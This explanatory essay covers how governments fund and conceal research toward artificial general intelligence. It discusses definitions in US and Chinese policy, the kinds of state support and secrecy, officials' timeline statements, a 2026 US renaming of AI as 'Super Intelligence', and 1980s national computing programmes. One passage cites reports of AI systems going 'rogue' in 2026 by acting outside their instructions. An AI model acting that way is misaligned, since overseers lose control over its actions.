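# Government Funding and Secrecy of Research Toward Artificial General Intelligence

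## What is government research toward AGI, and in what senses can it be secret?

Government research toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) is work that a state funds or makes possible and that leads toward AI able to match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. Private companies build most of the leading systems today, but governments fund laboratories, buy from the companies, and supply computing centres, electricity and data. Several governments do this while describing AGI as distant or as a distraction. Some of the work appears in published plans and contracts, but some is classified, meaning that the state legally restricts its content to people with security clearance. Outsiders cannot say with confidence how much is classified.

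Any estimate of how much secret government research toward AGI exists depends on what counts as research toward AGI and what "secret" means. People often choose these definitions without noticing.

### What counts as AGI

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, traces the term "AGI" to 1997, when it was used in contrast to expert systems, which applied hand-written rules and worked only in narrow fields. Companies such as OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s to describe a machine intelligence that would rival human intelligence and eventually surpass it. AI Now says they later made it central to their marketing. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defines AGI financially, as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

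Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. Its boundary with AGI is blurry, because "match or exceed" sets no upper limit and a superintelligent system would also meet most definitions of AGI. Some people in the industry do distinguish the two. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) reports that in 2025 Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The US government made the terms more confusing in 2026 by adopting "Super Intelligence" as an official name for AI of any kind.

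Official definitions of AGI deserve more attention than company ones because public money and legal duties can depend on them. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an AGI steering committee in the US Department of Defense. The bill, US Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), defines AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems for specific tasks in defined domains. The word "potential" loosens this human-level standard considerably, because a system that falls short today might still qualify if someone can argue that it will reach that level. The committee would also analyse "enabling technologies", including frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time), brain-like chips, cognitive science, new microelectronics and infrastructure. Even under a human-level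 definition, much of computer science can count as research toward AGI.

Congress enacted a revised version that December as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), still directs the committee to prepare for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It no longer defines AGI, although the Pentagon must report on the subject by January 2027.

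Chinese policy texts use the term even more loosely. In 2023 the city of Beijing issued 21 measures to promote its "AGI sector", but the official English text (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023) does not define the term. It mostly describes everyday uses for "AGI technologies", such as answering residents' questions about government services, guiding patients and assisting diagnosis, controlling financial risk, and supporting autonomous driving. Only one of the 21 measures concerns new routes to AGI itself, through basic theory, general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence (AI that acts through a body such as a robot's) and brain-inspired systems.

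Language explains part of this. Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. The closest thing to an official definition that Heide cites is from the state-run *Economic Daily*, which describes an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability" and makes no comparison with people. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of expert comments on China's new Five-Year Plan, Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, argues that "general" in the Chinese term refers to the tool's range of uses, whereas American definitions stress humanlike intelligence. On that reading, general AI may already exist, and the trade paper *China Electronics News* (2024)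 wrote that AI had entered its "general" stage with large models.

Costigan's reading does not settle every case. Xinhua, the state news agency, translated the draft plan's phrase as "artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), and some Chinese institutes clearly aim at human cognitive abilities. The Chinese term covers both meanings, so a reader has to work out from each document which one its drafters intended.

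The choice of definition affects how much spending counts as AGI research. Funding for a language model that directs hospital patients to the right department counts as funding for AGI technology under Beijing's measures, but not under Rounds's definition, by which the model is a narrow system for a defined domain. Counting Chinese spending by policy titles and American spending by Rounds's definition would therefore show a gap that the definitions produced. A loose definition may suit a city that wants to attract firms, since more of them qualify. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, distinguishes technological, sociotechnical and regulatory purposes for defining such terms, and a definition that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

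### Four kinds of state support

Government support for AGI research is clearest when a programme names AGI as its goal. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the standard example. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it in 2020 with backing from the city and China's science ministry. According to Johnson, its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of a human. BIGAI's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* (2026) records that in 2023 the institute and Peking University set up a national key laboratory that also has general AI in its name.

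Whether a programme is labelled "AGI" is weak evidence of whether it is research toward AGI. A Beijing Municipal Government work report described BIGAI's virtual child Tongtong, which already exists, as "based on artificial general intelligence technology". That fits the loose Chinese usage far better than Rounds's definition. In the United States, the Pentagon committee has AGI in its remit, but it studies the subject and builds nothing. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about a billion dollars on broad advances in AI. The AI Now Institute regards it as an early version of the AGI promise and as a failure. A search for programmes with "AGI" in the title would miss it, because the term did not yet exist.

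General AI research, a much larger category, is work that would contribute to AGI if AGI is possible and that has other justifications if it is not. China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 includes a lot of it. In Euclera's English translation, the plan promises support for AI chips, model architectures, more efficient training, and research on interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs). It mentions general AI itself at the end of a sentence about agents, robots and swarms, in the phrase "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". A separate entry under brain science promises a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) nonetheless calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which suggests how rarely such documents name the goal.

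Governments also buy from companies that pursue AGI. A ministry that pays for a chatbot to summarise documents may have no interest in AGI, but its money helps sustain a developer that does. Governments can also use purchases deliberately to support developers. Rounds's bill listed purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees among the funding methods for the Pentagon committee to consider, though the enacted version refers only to broad resource requirements. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum that China's finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in public procurement. The developer Zhipu AI adapted its models to Chinese-made chips because, according to Sun, large public contracts in effect require them.

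Infrastructure is the hardest kind to assign to a purpose. It includes electricity, data, and compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI, which analysts measure in operations or chips). The Chinese plan provides for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, siting them together with green power, and national datasets for training models. Guangdong's 2023 policy for a "general artificial intelligence industry" includes a national computing hub among its 22 measures, according to InvestHK's *Guangdong issued “22 Implementation Opinions” on development of the General Artificial Intelligence*. The same cluster can train a frontier model one month and run a city's traffic software the next. Unless its operator publishes a log of what ran on it, outsiders can't tell what share of the cost went toward AGI.

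Few programmes belong to the first kind, so any funding total depends heavily on where the line between the kinds is drawn. Anhui province's plan for "general AI" from 2023 to 2025, which survives in a local copy, the Xuancheng Science and Technology Bureau's *安徽省通用人工智能创新发展三年行动计划（2023—2025年）* (2023), treats computing power as the precondition, data as the foundation and models as the core. A follow-up policy, Anhui Provincial People's Government's *Anhui Province issues Several Policies for Building a High Ground for Innovation* (2025), offers outstanding applications 20 percent of their development cost, up to a million yuan each. At an event covered in Hong's *2025全国通用人工智能创新应用大赛圆满收官* (2025), a provincial official said that by December 2025 the province had paid out 308 million yuan, a little over $40 million, under two versions of its special policies, apparently the follow-up policy and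 its predecessor. All of this counts as AGI funding if programmes are classified by title. Much of it probably falls outside Rounds's definition, since subsidies for applications tend to fund narrow systems, but the official's single figure doesn't show how much.

Targets for the size of the AI industry are even more misleading if read as AGI budgets. Guangdong's policy aimed for a core AI industry of more than 300 billion yuan (over $40 billion) by 2025, according to Xinhua's *广东探索打造大湾区数据特区* (2023). That target is nearly a thousand times what Anhui has paid out. It is safer to give a separate figure for each kind of support and to add them only when stating the definition used.

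### Five things a state can hide

A state can hide all of an AGI programme or only parts of it, so the term "secret AGI programme" can describe very different situations. The most complete form is the covert project, whose existence the state conceals from other states or from the public. A black budget conceals less, because the public may know that an agency spends money, but the government does not publish the purpose, and often not the amount. A publicly known programme can also keep its methods, results or model weights secret. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are a special case because anyone who copies them has the model without needing to understand how it was made.

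A government can disclose some parts of a project and keep others secret. For example, a defence ministry might announce that it will pay an AI company up to $200 million to adapt the company's model for military work, but classify the uses.

| What can be hidden | What outsiders lack if it is | In the invented contract |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Any sign that the programme is there | Public, since the ministry announced it |
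| Budget | The sum or its purpose | The ceiling is public; the split between tasks is not |
| Methods | How developers train and adapt the system | The company guards its training methods; the ministry classifies the adaptation |
| Results | What the system can do, and what the state does with it | Classified |
| Model weights | The means to run or copy the model | The company keeps the original; the adapted copy sits on a classified network |

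This contract is only partly public. The announcement gives the supplier's name and the most the ministry will pay, but almost no information about what the money achieves.

None of the five follows reliably from another. Anyone can use and test a commercial chatbot whose weights are closed, so its results are fairly open while the weights are secret. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its R1 model in 2025 for anyone to download. Releasing weights still leaves the training data private unless the developer publishes it separately. The Pentagon's AGI committee is also partly open. The statute makes public its existence, its members and the unclassified part of its report, and allows a classified annex for the rest.

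Claims about hidden AGI work often mix documented fact, inference and guesswork. The statute shows that the committee may keep some findings secret in that annex, but whether it will have anything dramatic to put there is a guess. An analyst who sees a state buy far more chips than its published projects need, and concludes that it has unpublished ones, is making an inference. A lack of public evidence does not help to sort such claims, because a well-hidden programme looks the same from outside as no programme at all.

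### State secrets and company secrets

Much of the secrecy around advanced AI is commercial and involves no classification. Under state secrecy law, officials decide what to classify, only cleared people may see it, and only the state can lift the restriction. A company uses employment contracts and restricted access to protect its lead over competitors, and it can publish whenever it likes unless a customer or government forbids it. DeepSeek made such a choice when it released R1. Sun calls the release a commercial bet that also happened to serve the Chinese state's goals. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes the usual contrast between closed American models and open Chinese ones, but adds that nothing in the Five-Year Plan stops a Chinese company such as Alibaba from closing its own.

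The two kinds of secrecy overlap because private laboratories do most frontier work. To hide how a state laboratory trains its models, a government would have to classify the research. If it buys from a company with closed models, the methods and weights are already secret, so it needs to classify only how it uses the model. In the invented contract, the ministry could truthfully tell a legislator that information about how the model works belongs to the company, and the company could truthfully say that the ministry has classified the model's uses.

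China's plan could lead to a similar overlap in a different way. It would bring major corporate research projects into the national science programme and give leading companies more freedom to choose technical approaches and partners and to divide the funds. Ben Murphy, a translation manager at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes in the forum that the plan does not specify how corporate projects would join. Where they do, companies may hold the records of state-funded research, and an outsider who finds nothing published will often be unable to tell whether an official or a business manager decided against publication.

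## What have governments said about how near AGI is?

Officials' statements about the arrival of AGI are easier to check than their governments' funding because the statements are public, but few are forecasts. In 2025 a former White House adviser predicted something like AGI within a few years, while a serving adviser argued against fears of a single dominant superintelligence and gave no date. In 2026 President Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence", but the new name refers to the same technology as before, not to machines that have overtaken people. China's current Five-Year Plan treats general AI as something to explore.

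### Washington's advisers in 2025

In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025), a podcast interview from 4 March, Ben Buchanan said he expected "extraordinarily capable" systems that would fit the term AGI in the next couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency", which runs to January 2029. Buchanan had been the top adviser on AI in Joe Biden's White House and left government when Biden did.

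Buchanan, a former official speaking for himself, made a weaker forecast than the episode's title suggests. He disliked the term "AGI", which he said usually means a system capable of almost any cognitive task a human can do, and he was not sure that such a system would exist within about four years. He did expect "something like that", a system of remarkable breadth that would in some cases exceed human abilities, more or less regardless of the discipline. When Klein asked whether this meant systems that could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, Buchanan agreed, then added "or key parts" of such jobs.

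Klein's other contacts went further. Over the previous couple of months, people in AI laboratories and in government had told him that AGI would arrive within two to three years, when they had previously expected it to take five to ten years, or ten to fifteen. He found them convincing. He described AGI as a system that could do basically anything a person can do behind a computer, and do it better than most people. That definition excludes physical work and requires more than the average person's skill, while Buchanan's usual definition requires human-level ability at almost any cognitive task. A system might meet either definition first, so the two forecasts can't simply be averaged. By late 2026, neither forecast period had ended.

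Buchanan explained his view by saying that, as a White House adviser with no company to promote, he had watched trend lines that "looked very clear". It would be a guess to say he had also seen secret results. He said AI was the first revolutionary technology in about a century that the Defense Department had basically not funded, so officials by default lacked the understanding they had of nuclear weapons, space or the early internet. This is a fair description of today's frontier models, but it is too sweeping as history, because the department funded AI research in the 1980s through the Strategic Computing Initiative.

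The new administration took a different tone. On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes the main points of the post. Sacks wrote that five large American companies were competing on frontier models and none had taken control, and that open-source models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost. He expected many specialised applications "instead of a single superintelligence capturing all the value".

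In the passages Axios quotes, Sacks argues about who would hold the power and the profits, and makes no claim about when AGI will arrive. His point about competition would still hold if five companies all reached AGI within a few months of each other, so his post and Buchanan's forecast could both be right.

Sacks wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that people had to supply context, prompt them heavily, check the output and repeat the process before a business got much value. He did not conclude from this that AGI was some way off, though someone who thinks AGI requires a machine to choose its own goals could infer that. He also warned that the race could change.

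By the autumn of 2026, Sacks's description needed qualifying. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) refers to numerous security incidents that year in which AI had gone "rogue", and reports that the developer Anthropic had listed existential risk to humanity among the risk factors in its share-offering prospectus. A system that goes outside its instructions may still be pursuing an assigned goal by a route nobody approved, but it is no longer the passive tool Sacks described, which did nothing useful until someone prompted it and checked the result. The same article describes the latest models as extremely good at particular actions but "nowhere near" superintelligence. That is a technology journalist's opinion about a much higher standard than AGI, so it doesn't settle whether Buchanan was right.

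Congress avoided saying when AGI might arrive. It told the Pentagon's AGI committee to prepare for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, which is reasonable whether such systems are three or thirty years away.

### A new official name

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that artificial intelligence would "hereinafter" officially be called "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". RedState's *Trump* (2026), an article on a conservative American site, reproduces long passages of the speech. Trump said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", promised not to stifle something that many people thought would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and declared that whoever wins super intelligence "wins". He didn't define winning, and the passages about it could equally describe a race to AGI or a contest over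 sales or data centres.

Trump also mocked people who warn that AI could "kill us all", according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. In the same address, he called the technology amazing. Dismissing a technology's danger is different from doubting that it will arrive, although politicians often do both.

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, used the new vocabulary at the UN Security Council the next day. He said that prosperity would come from "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence, responsible companies that build it" and free people. He also listed the law enforcement tools available against its harmful uses. Kratsios was talking about AI in general, but anyone who knows only the ordinary meaning of superintelligence would think he meant that machines far beyond the best human minds were already on the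 market. Readers can't rely on spelling to tell the two meanings apart, because the government writes the official term as two words and MeriTalk prints it as one.

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists among its presidential actions. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text. The order requires executive agencies, as far as the law permits, to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It also says the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Agencies need not change earlier regulations, contracts or grants. Statutes keep their wording, since only Congress can change it.

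Private companies may still say "AI". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the order places no obligation on them and has no enforcement provision. Trump went further than the order on 8 October, when he posted that the White House considered people "THE ENEMY" if they used the old term, though he named no penalty.

### Why the name is no forecast

The third section of the order defines the new term, "Super Intelligence", as the technologies covered by the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. Under that definition, AI is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, for objectives that people have set.

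A system can meet that definition at any level of ability. A program that recommends films or filters spam can qualify without matching a person at anything else. Definitions of AGI require a particular level of ability and mostly leave open how a system reaches it. A country could therefore have many systems that officially count as Super Intelligence and still not have AGI.

The new name did not widen the scope of federal policy either. Trump signed an earlier executive order on 23 January 2025, when the government still said "artificial intelligence". That order, reproduced by the online legal database Counsel Stack, takes its definition from the same section of the US Code as the order issued twenty months later.

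Agencies then passed the definition down to their personnel. Navy guidance, described in *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*, says that modern systems surpass traditional definitions of AI, but it defines Super Intelligence by the traditional definition of AI. In October the Marine Corps told its personnel that the term covers the same technologies as before and that the rules on security, privacy and purchasing have not changed. The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports both changes and quotes the department's assurance that existing programmes "will continue uninterrupted under the new banner".

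The reasons officials gave for the change concern image more than timing. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the old name suggests a technology that merely imitates or automates human intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that Trump compared "artificial intelligence" to "fake news". The Hindustan Times connects the order to the industry's unpopularity, citing a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. That motive is the newspaper's interpretation. It fits Trump's complaint about the word "artificial", but the order's text does not mention public opinion.

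The order's first section describes frontier systems as doing "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", and as increasingly representing "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". This is praise for existing systems. It doesn't compare them with people across most cognitive tasks, set a threshold or predict a year. It isn't a forecast, because it would be hard to name a result in 2027 that could prove it wrong.

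A later definition could change this. The order gives Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence that reflects the capabilities praised in the order's first section. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a legal analysis, says the proposal could lead to amendments to statutes that refer to AI. If Congress adopted a definition that set a threshold of ability, people could test whether a system was "Super Intelligent". The proposal was due in late November 2026, and Arnold & Porter note that the order does not say whether it will be made public.

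For now, the US government's vocabulary reverses the usual order of the terms. Business Today gives the conventional sequence as narrow AI, then human-level AGI, then superintelligence. In American government documents, a spam filter may now count as Super Intelligence, while AGI, which the executive order does not mention, remains a distant or disputed achievement. The confusion could also affect legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, with penalties that Tom's Hardware compares to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The bill is aimed at systems that surpass people, but under the executive order's definition it would also ban mail-sorting software.

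The renaming makes titles even less reliable as evidence of government work toward AGI. A search for "super intelligence" in federal records from October 2026 onward will return logistics software and chatbots along with any research on systems that might surpass people. An office with the term in its name may be doing the same work it did before the renaming, as the Pentagon's is.

### Doubt, silence and changes of tone

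Officials who play down AGI may be doubting that it is near, denying that it is dangerous, or denying that one company or country will control it. The common description of governments as doubting AGI but funding it anyway can blur these positions. In his post, Sacks denied that one company or country would control AGI and made light of the danger. Trump also made light of the danger in his speech. Neither the post nor the speech is good evidence that the White House expected AGI to take decades.

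The administration's tone did change. In August 2025 Sacks stressed how much help models still needed from people. Thirteen months later Trump stressed in his order how far the technology had exceeded what its founders imagined. The systems had improved, but the political reasons to praise them had also grown stronger, and the order cites no test or measurement that would show how much each contributed to the change. Neither text contains a forecast, so the change in tone is not a move from a late forecast to an early one.

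China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 gives no date for AGI either. Its promise to explore pathways towards general AI suggests that the planners do not think anyone has settled on a route. Elsewhere, the looser meaning of the Chinese term can make general AI sound as if it already exists. Translating such descriptions as claims about human-level AI would wrongly imply that Chinese officials believe AGI exists, when their national plan is to look for ways to reach it.

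The next U.S. document that might contain an official view is the Pentagon's report on AGI, due by January 2027. If its unclassified part gives no date for AGI, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the committee declined to make a forecast or made one and classified it.

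## Why fund research toward something you doubt is near?

A government that doubts AGI is near may still fund research toward it. It may want insurance in case it is wrong, value what the research produces along the way, fear a rival, or want to build up an industry. The officials who fund the research may also not be the ones who doubt. Another possibility, and the only one that requires insincerity about AGI, is that officials express doubt in public because it is useful, whatever they believe in private.

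These explanations are hard to tell apart in current programmes because most of them would lead to similar spending. The 1980s are easier to study. Japan, the United States and Britain all launched national programmes of research toward machine intelligence between 1982 and 1984, and the results and some of the arguments among officials are known.

### Japan, the United States and Britain in the 1980s

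Japan moved first, in 1982, when its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. MITI had helped build up Japan's steel, car and memory-chip industries, and had decided that information technology came next. The project combined parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once, with logic programming, in which a program is a set of facts and rules from which the computer proves the answer to a question. Its planners wanted a machine that made between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second, at a time when a typical workstation made about 100,000.

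The project ran until 1994 and cost a little under 57 billion yen, or about $320 million. It produced five working parallel machines and a new generation of researchers, but it failed commercially. Ordinary computers improved quickly and overtook the specialised ones, and the logic languages never connected the hardware to AI applications as cleanly as the planners had hoped. A MITI committee later credited the project with major contributions, though it had an interest in justifying the project.

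The American response came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. The published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), proposed computers that could see, understand speech, and plan and reason with "human-like" capabilities. DARPA chose three military demonstrations: a vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for pilots, and a system to help manage a naval battle. It expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. It said the goals were achievable and that people should not underestimate the benefits to the civilian economy.

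*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, puts the programme's final cost at $1,000,417,775.68. The figure is less exact than it looks, because the document DARPA released in answer to a freedom of information request didn't say whether the money had been spent or only committed. Insiders also told the historians that funds for secret programmes had passed into and out of the budget, and a former DARPA manager estimated that the two flows roughly cancelled out.

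The programme did not achieve machine intelligence. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) had looked the most promising at the start, but they disappointed. Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded their 1983 goals, and the navy received two usable planning systems. By the late 1980s DARPA had quietly replaced the original goal with faster computers for scientific calculation.

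DARPA's leaders were more divided about these goals than the plan suggested. Robert Kahn, who founded the programme and ran the agency's computing office, was convinced that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for large advances, but he thought no one could say what the research would produce or when. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would not pay for a programme described that way and demanded applications and dates. According to Roland and Shiman, Kahn found the rewritten plan "inflammatory". He agreed to supply timelines only if the document named no author, and DARPA published a ten-year schedule.

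Britain's Alvey Programme was named after John Alvey, the British Telecom technology director who chaired the committee that proposed it. Japan had invited Britain to join its Fifth Generation project, but a British delegation that visited in October 1981 concluded that collaboration would work only in narrow areas and that Britain would do better to copy the approach. In April 1983 Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, announced the programme to Parliament, giving "the increasing threat of overseas competition" as the background (Hansard, the official record of debates, 1983). The research would cost about £350 million over five years, with the government paying around £200 million. It would cover software engineering, advanced chips, how people interact with machines, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", the programme's name for AI.

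Jenkin promised much less than DARPA did. He said that the label "fifth generation" was not wholly accurate and that nobody could guarantee success. He wanted products that British companies could sell. By June 1984 the programme had given technical approval to 47 projects, accounting for £60 million of the public money (Hansard, 1984). *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987) gives the scheduled end as June 1988, but the programme ran until 1990. *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* (Stansell) reports that a committee called for another $1.5 billion to extend the programme's results while it was still under way. The approvals and the request for more money show that the programme was active, but not that it met Jenkin's test of moving research "out of the backroom and into the showroom".

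The three cases show how a state can fund such research for reasons that have little to do with a forecast. None perfectly matches a government today that doubts AGI is near, because officials then were mostly promoting machine intelligence rather than playing it down.

### Insurance against surprise

DARPA's stated mission resembles insurance. The United States created the agency after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. According to an archived DARPA description, its original task was to prevent technological surprise. It later took on creating surprise for adversaries as well, and now gives its mission as "to create and prevent technological surprise for our national security". DARPA's leaflet *Creating Breakthrough Technologies for National Security* describes the agency's investments as giving the country "options". Someone can buy an option without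 expecting to use it, so an official who thinks AGI unlikely can sincerely support such a programme.

Officials can justify funding AGI research even if they think a rival is unlikely to get there first. Suppose, using invented figures, that a research programme costs $20 billion. Officials see a 3 percent chance that a rival gets AGI first, and think this would cost their country $1 trillion. The expected loss is 3 percent of $1 trillion, or $30 billion. If the programme would halve the damage, it removes $15 billion of expected loss. If it also yields $15 billion in side benefits, such as better software and trained researchers, the total benefit is $30 billion and the net gain is $10 billion.

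Now suppose that the rival sees the programme and speeds up its own work, raising its chance of getting AGI first from 3 to 5 percent. The programme still halves the damage to $500 billion, but the expected loss is now 5 percent of that, or $25 billion, only $5 billion less than the original $30 billion. With the side benefits, the programme is worth $20 billion, which is what it costs.

All of these numbers are invented, so each row below changes one input and keeps the others fixed to show how much the answer depends on it.

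| Change to the example | Expected loss removed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15bn | $10bn |
| No side benefits | $15bn | −$5bn |
| Initial chance is 1%, not 3% | $5bn | $0 |
| Damage is $3tn, not $1tn | $45bn | $40bn |
| Programme raises the chance to 5% | $5bn | $0 |
| Programme raises the chance to 6% | $0 | −$5bn |

Without the side benefits, the insurance in this example loses money unless the initial chance is at least 4 percent. Nobody can distinguish a 3 percent chance from a 4 percent chance of an event that has never happened. The damage figure is just as uncertain, and an official who wants the programme approved can always make it larger. The calculation also treats a small chance of disaster as equivalent to a certain loss of the same average size. People who buy insurance usually pay more than their expected loss to avoid ruin, and a government might reasonably do the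 same.

The example does show that provocation matters a great deal, since two percentage points wipe out the whole gain. DARPA's mission has the same difficulty, because when one country develops a technology to create surprise, its rivals will want to insure against it. Researchers use formal models of races to study how rivals respond to each other and how secrecy changes their response.

If a programme is insurance, its funding should rise and fall with officials' estimate of the danger, and they should also pay for cheaper precautions, such as monitoring rivals and planning what to do if one succeeds. Congress's instruction to the Pentagon's AGI committee, to prepare for AGI without assuming a date, is consistent with insurance. DARPA's talk of options is too, but the agency talks that way about everything it funds. Calling a particular AI programme insurance is therefore an inference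 unless its sponsors have written down the risk it is meant to cover.

### Useful products and national industries

A government may also fund a programme mainly for its side benefits. Research toward general intelligence has to deal with language, vision and planning, and each of these is useful even if no one ever combines them into AGI. The best evidence from the 1980s is DART, a logistics program that came out of Strategic Computing and was used by the US military in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART contributed enough to the war effort to justify everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. They do not show the calculation, and people who worked on such a programme have an obvious reason to repeat the claim.

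DARPA takes credit for a longer list of successes, including the internet, automated voice recognition and GPS receivers small enough for consumer devices. Such a list can't show the average return, though. Roland and Shiman suggest that as many as 85 percent of the agency's attempts may fail, and note that its directors never mention Strategic Computing when they describe past successes to Congress.

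Governments may fund research toward general intelligence for the useful products it yields along the way, though they could often fund those products directly at lower cost. This explanation would look weak if a state kept funding general intelligence after the useful parts had appeared and the rest had stalled. DARPA instead dropped the goal and moved the money to faster computers. Beijing's 2023 measures, which mostly describe everyday services, also fit this explanation well.

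An official who funds AGI research for its products can be sincere about AGI and still mislead whoever provides the money. Kahn cared most about what he called the technology base, the general stock of chips, machines and skills. Cooper put military applications at the front of the plan because Congress would pay for them. DARPA's computing office had long done this kind of thing, sometimes rewriting university researchers' budgets in terms that Congress wanted to hear.

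A state may also fund AI research as industrial policy. Even if it could get excellent AI from foreign suppliers, it might pay to develop its own to create jobs and exports or to avoid dependence. The Alvey Programme is the clearest case. The committee recommended that the government pay 90 percent of the cost of some industrial projects, but Jenkin refused to pay more than half, because companies that risked little of their own money might neglect research that led to products they could sell. He also required participants to exploit the results within the United Kingdom. Someone who wanted machine intelligence as early as possible would have had little reason to impose either condition.

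Similar reasoning appears in Washington today. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, describes the race with China as a contest to get most of the world using American chips, models and applications. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, he says that "the metric is market share". Building AGI first is neither necessary nor sufficient to win on that measure. Krishnan also cites national security, so commerce isn't his only stated motive, but his remark shows that an official can talk urgently about a race without forecasting AGI.

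Industrial policy would be a poor explanation for a programme whose results no company could ever sell, such as a classified system for one intelligence agency. Industrial policy also has opponents inside government. In Britain, the Labour MP Bob Cryer asked whether the Alvey Programme was an admission of failure by a government that believed in free markets. In the United States, official auditors concluded in 1993 that DARPA had not been involved in major purchases of machines made by rivals to its two favoured suppliers. One of these suppliers, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy the next year. According to Roland and Shiman, some people thought DARPA's support had shielded the company from market forces for too long.

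### Fear of a rival

A government that fears a rival may fund research in response to what the rival spends and says, without making its own estimate about AGI. Officials often talk about this motive together with insurance, but the value of insurance depends on how likely the rival is to succeed. Fear can lead a government to spend even if the rival is pursuing something impossible, because no official wants to explain later why the country did nothing.

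The timing of the 1980s programmes supports this explanation. The United States and Britain both announced theirs within about a year of Japan's. Hansard (1984) records a speaker in March 1984 describing the Fifth Generation as a challenge that other countries would need to match, and the Alvey Programme as Britain's basis for doing so. The speaker said the Japanese government was reportedly investing about £200 million, the same amount the British government had committed. According to Roland and Shiman, many members of the US Congress found Japan's project more alarming than the Soviet Union.

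Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project was partly a tool for raising money. Roland and Shiman write that computer researchers saw the project as "both a threat and a lever". In the May 1983 draft of the American plan, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the rival that made the programme necessary, but most of the proposed research stayed much the same, so competition with either country was probably not the main reason for it. But some of the fear was real. Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, was especially worried about the Japanese project, and he and Cooper used DARPA money to commission a study of military uses of computing.

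Japan turned out to be a weaker rival than the politicians had feared. Strategic Computing cost about three times as much as the Fifth Generation, and the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade. Some supporters of the American programme conceded that Japan had been on the wrong technical path before the United States responded. In 1983 Kenneth Warren, a Conservative MP, told Parliament that Britain was at least ten years ahead of what the Japanese wanted in research, and that its real weakness was marketing. Fear of a rival could still explain the spending, because officials can sincerely fear a rival and be wrong about it. The best evidence against this explanation would be spending that began before the rival's programme, or that continued unchanged after the rival gave up.

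### Divided governments

The person who calls AGI distant and the person who signs the research contract may work in different offices, hold different beliefs and never need to agree. Both can be sincere even though the government seems to contradict itself.

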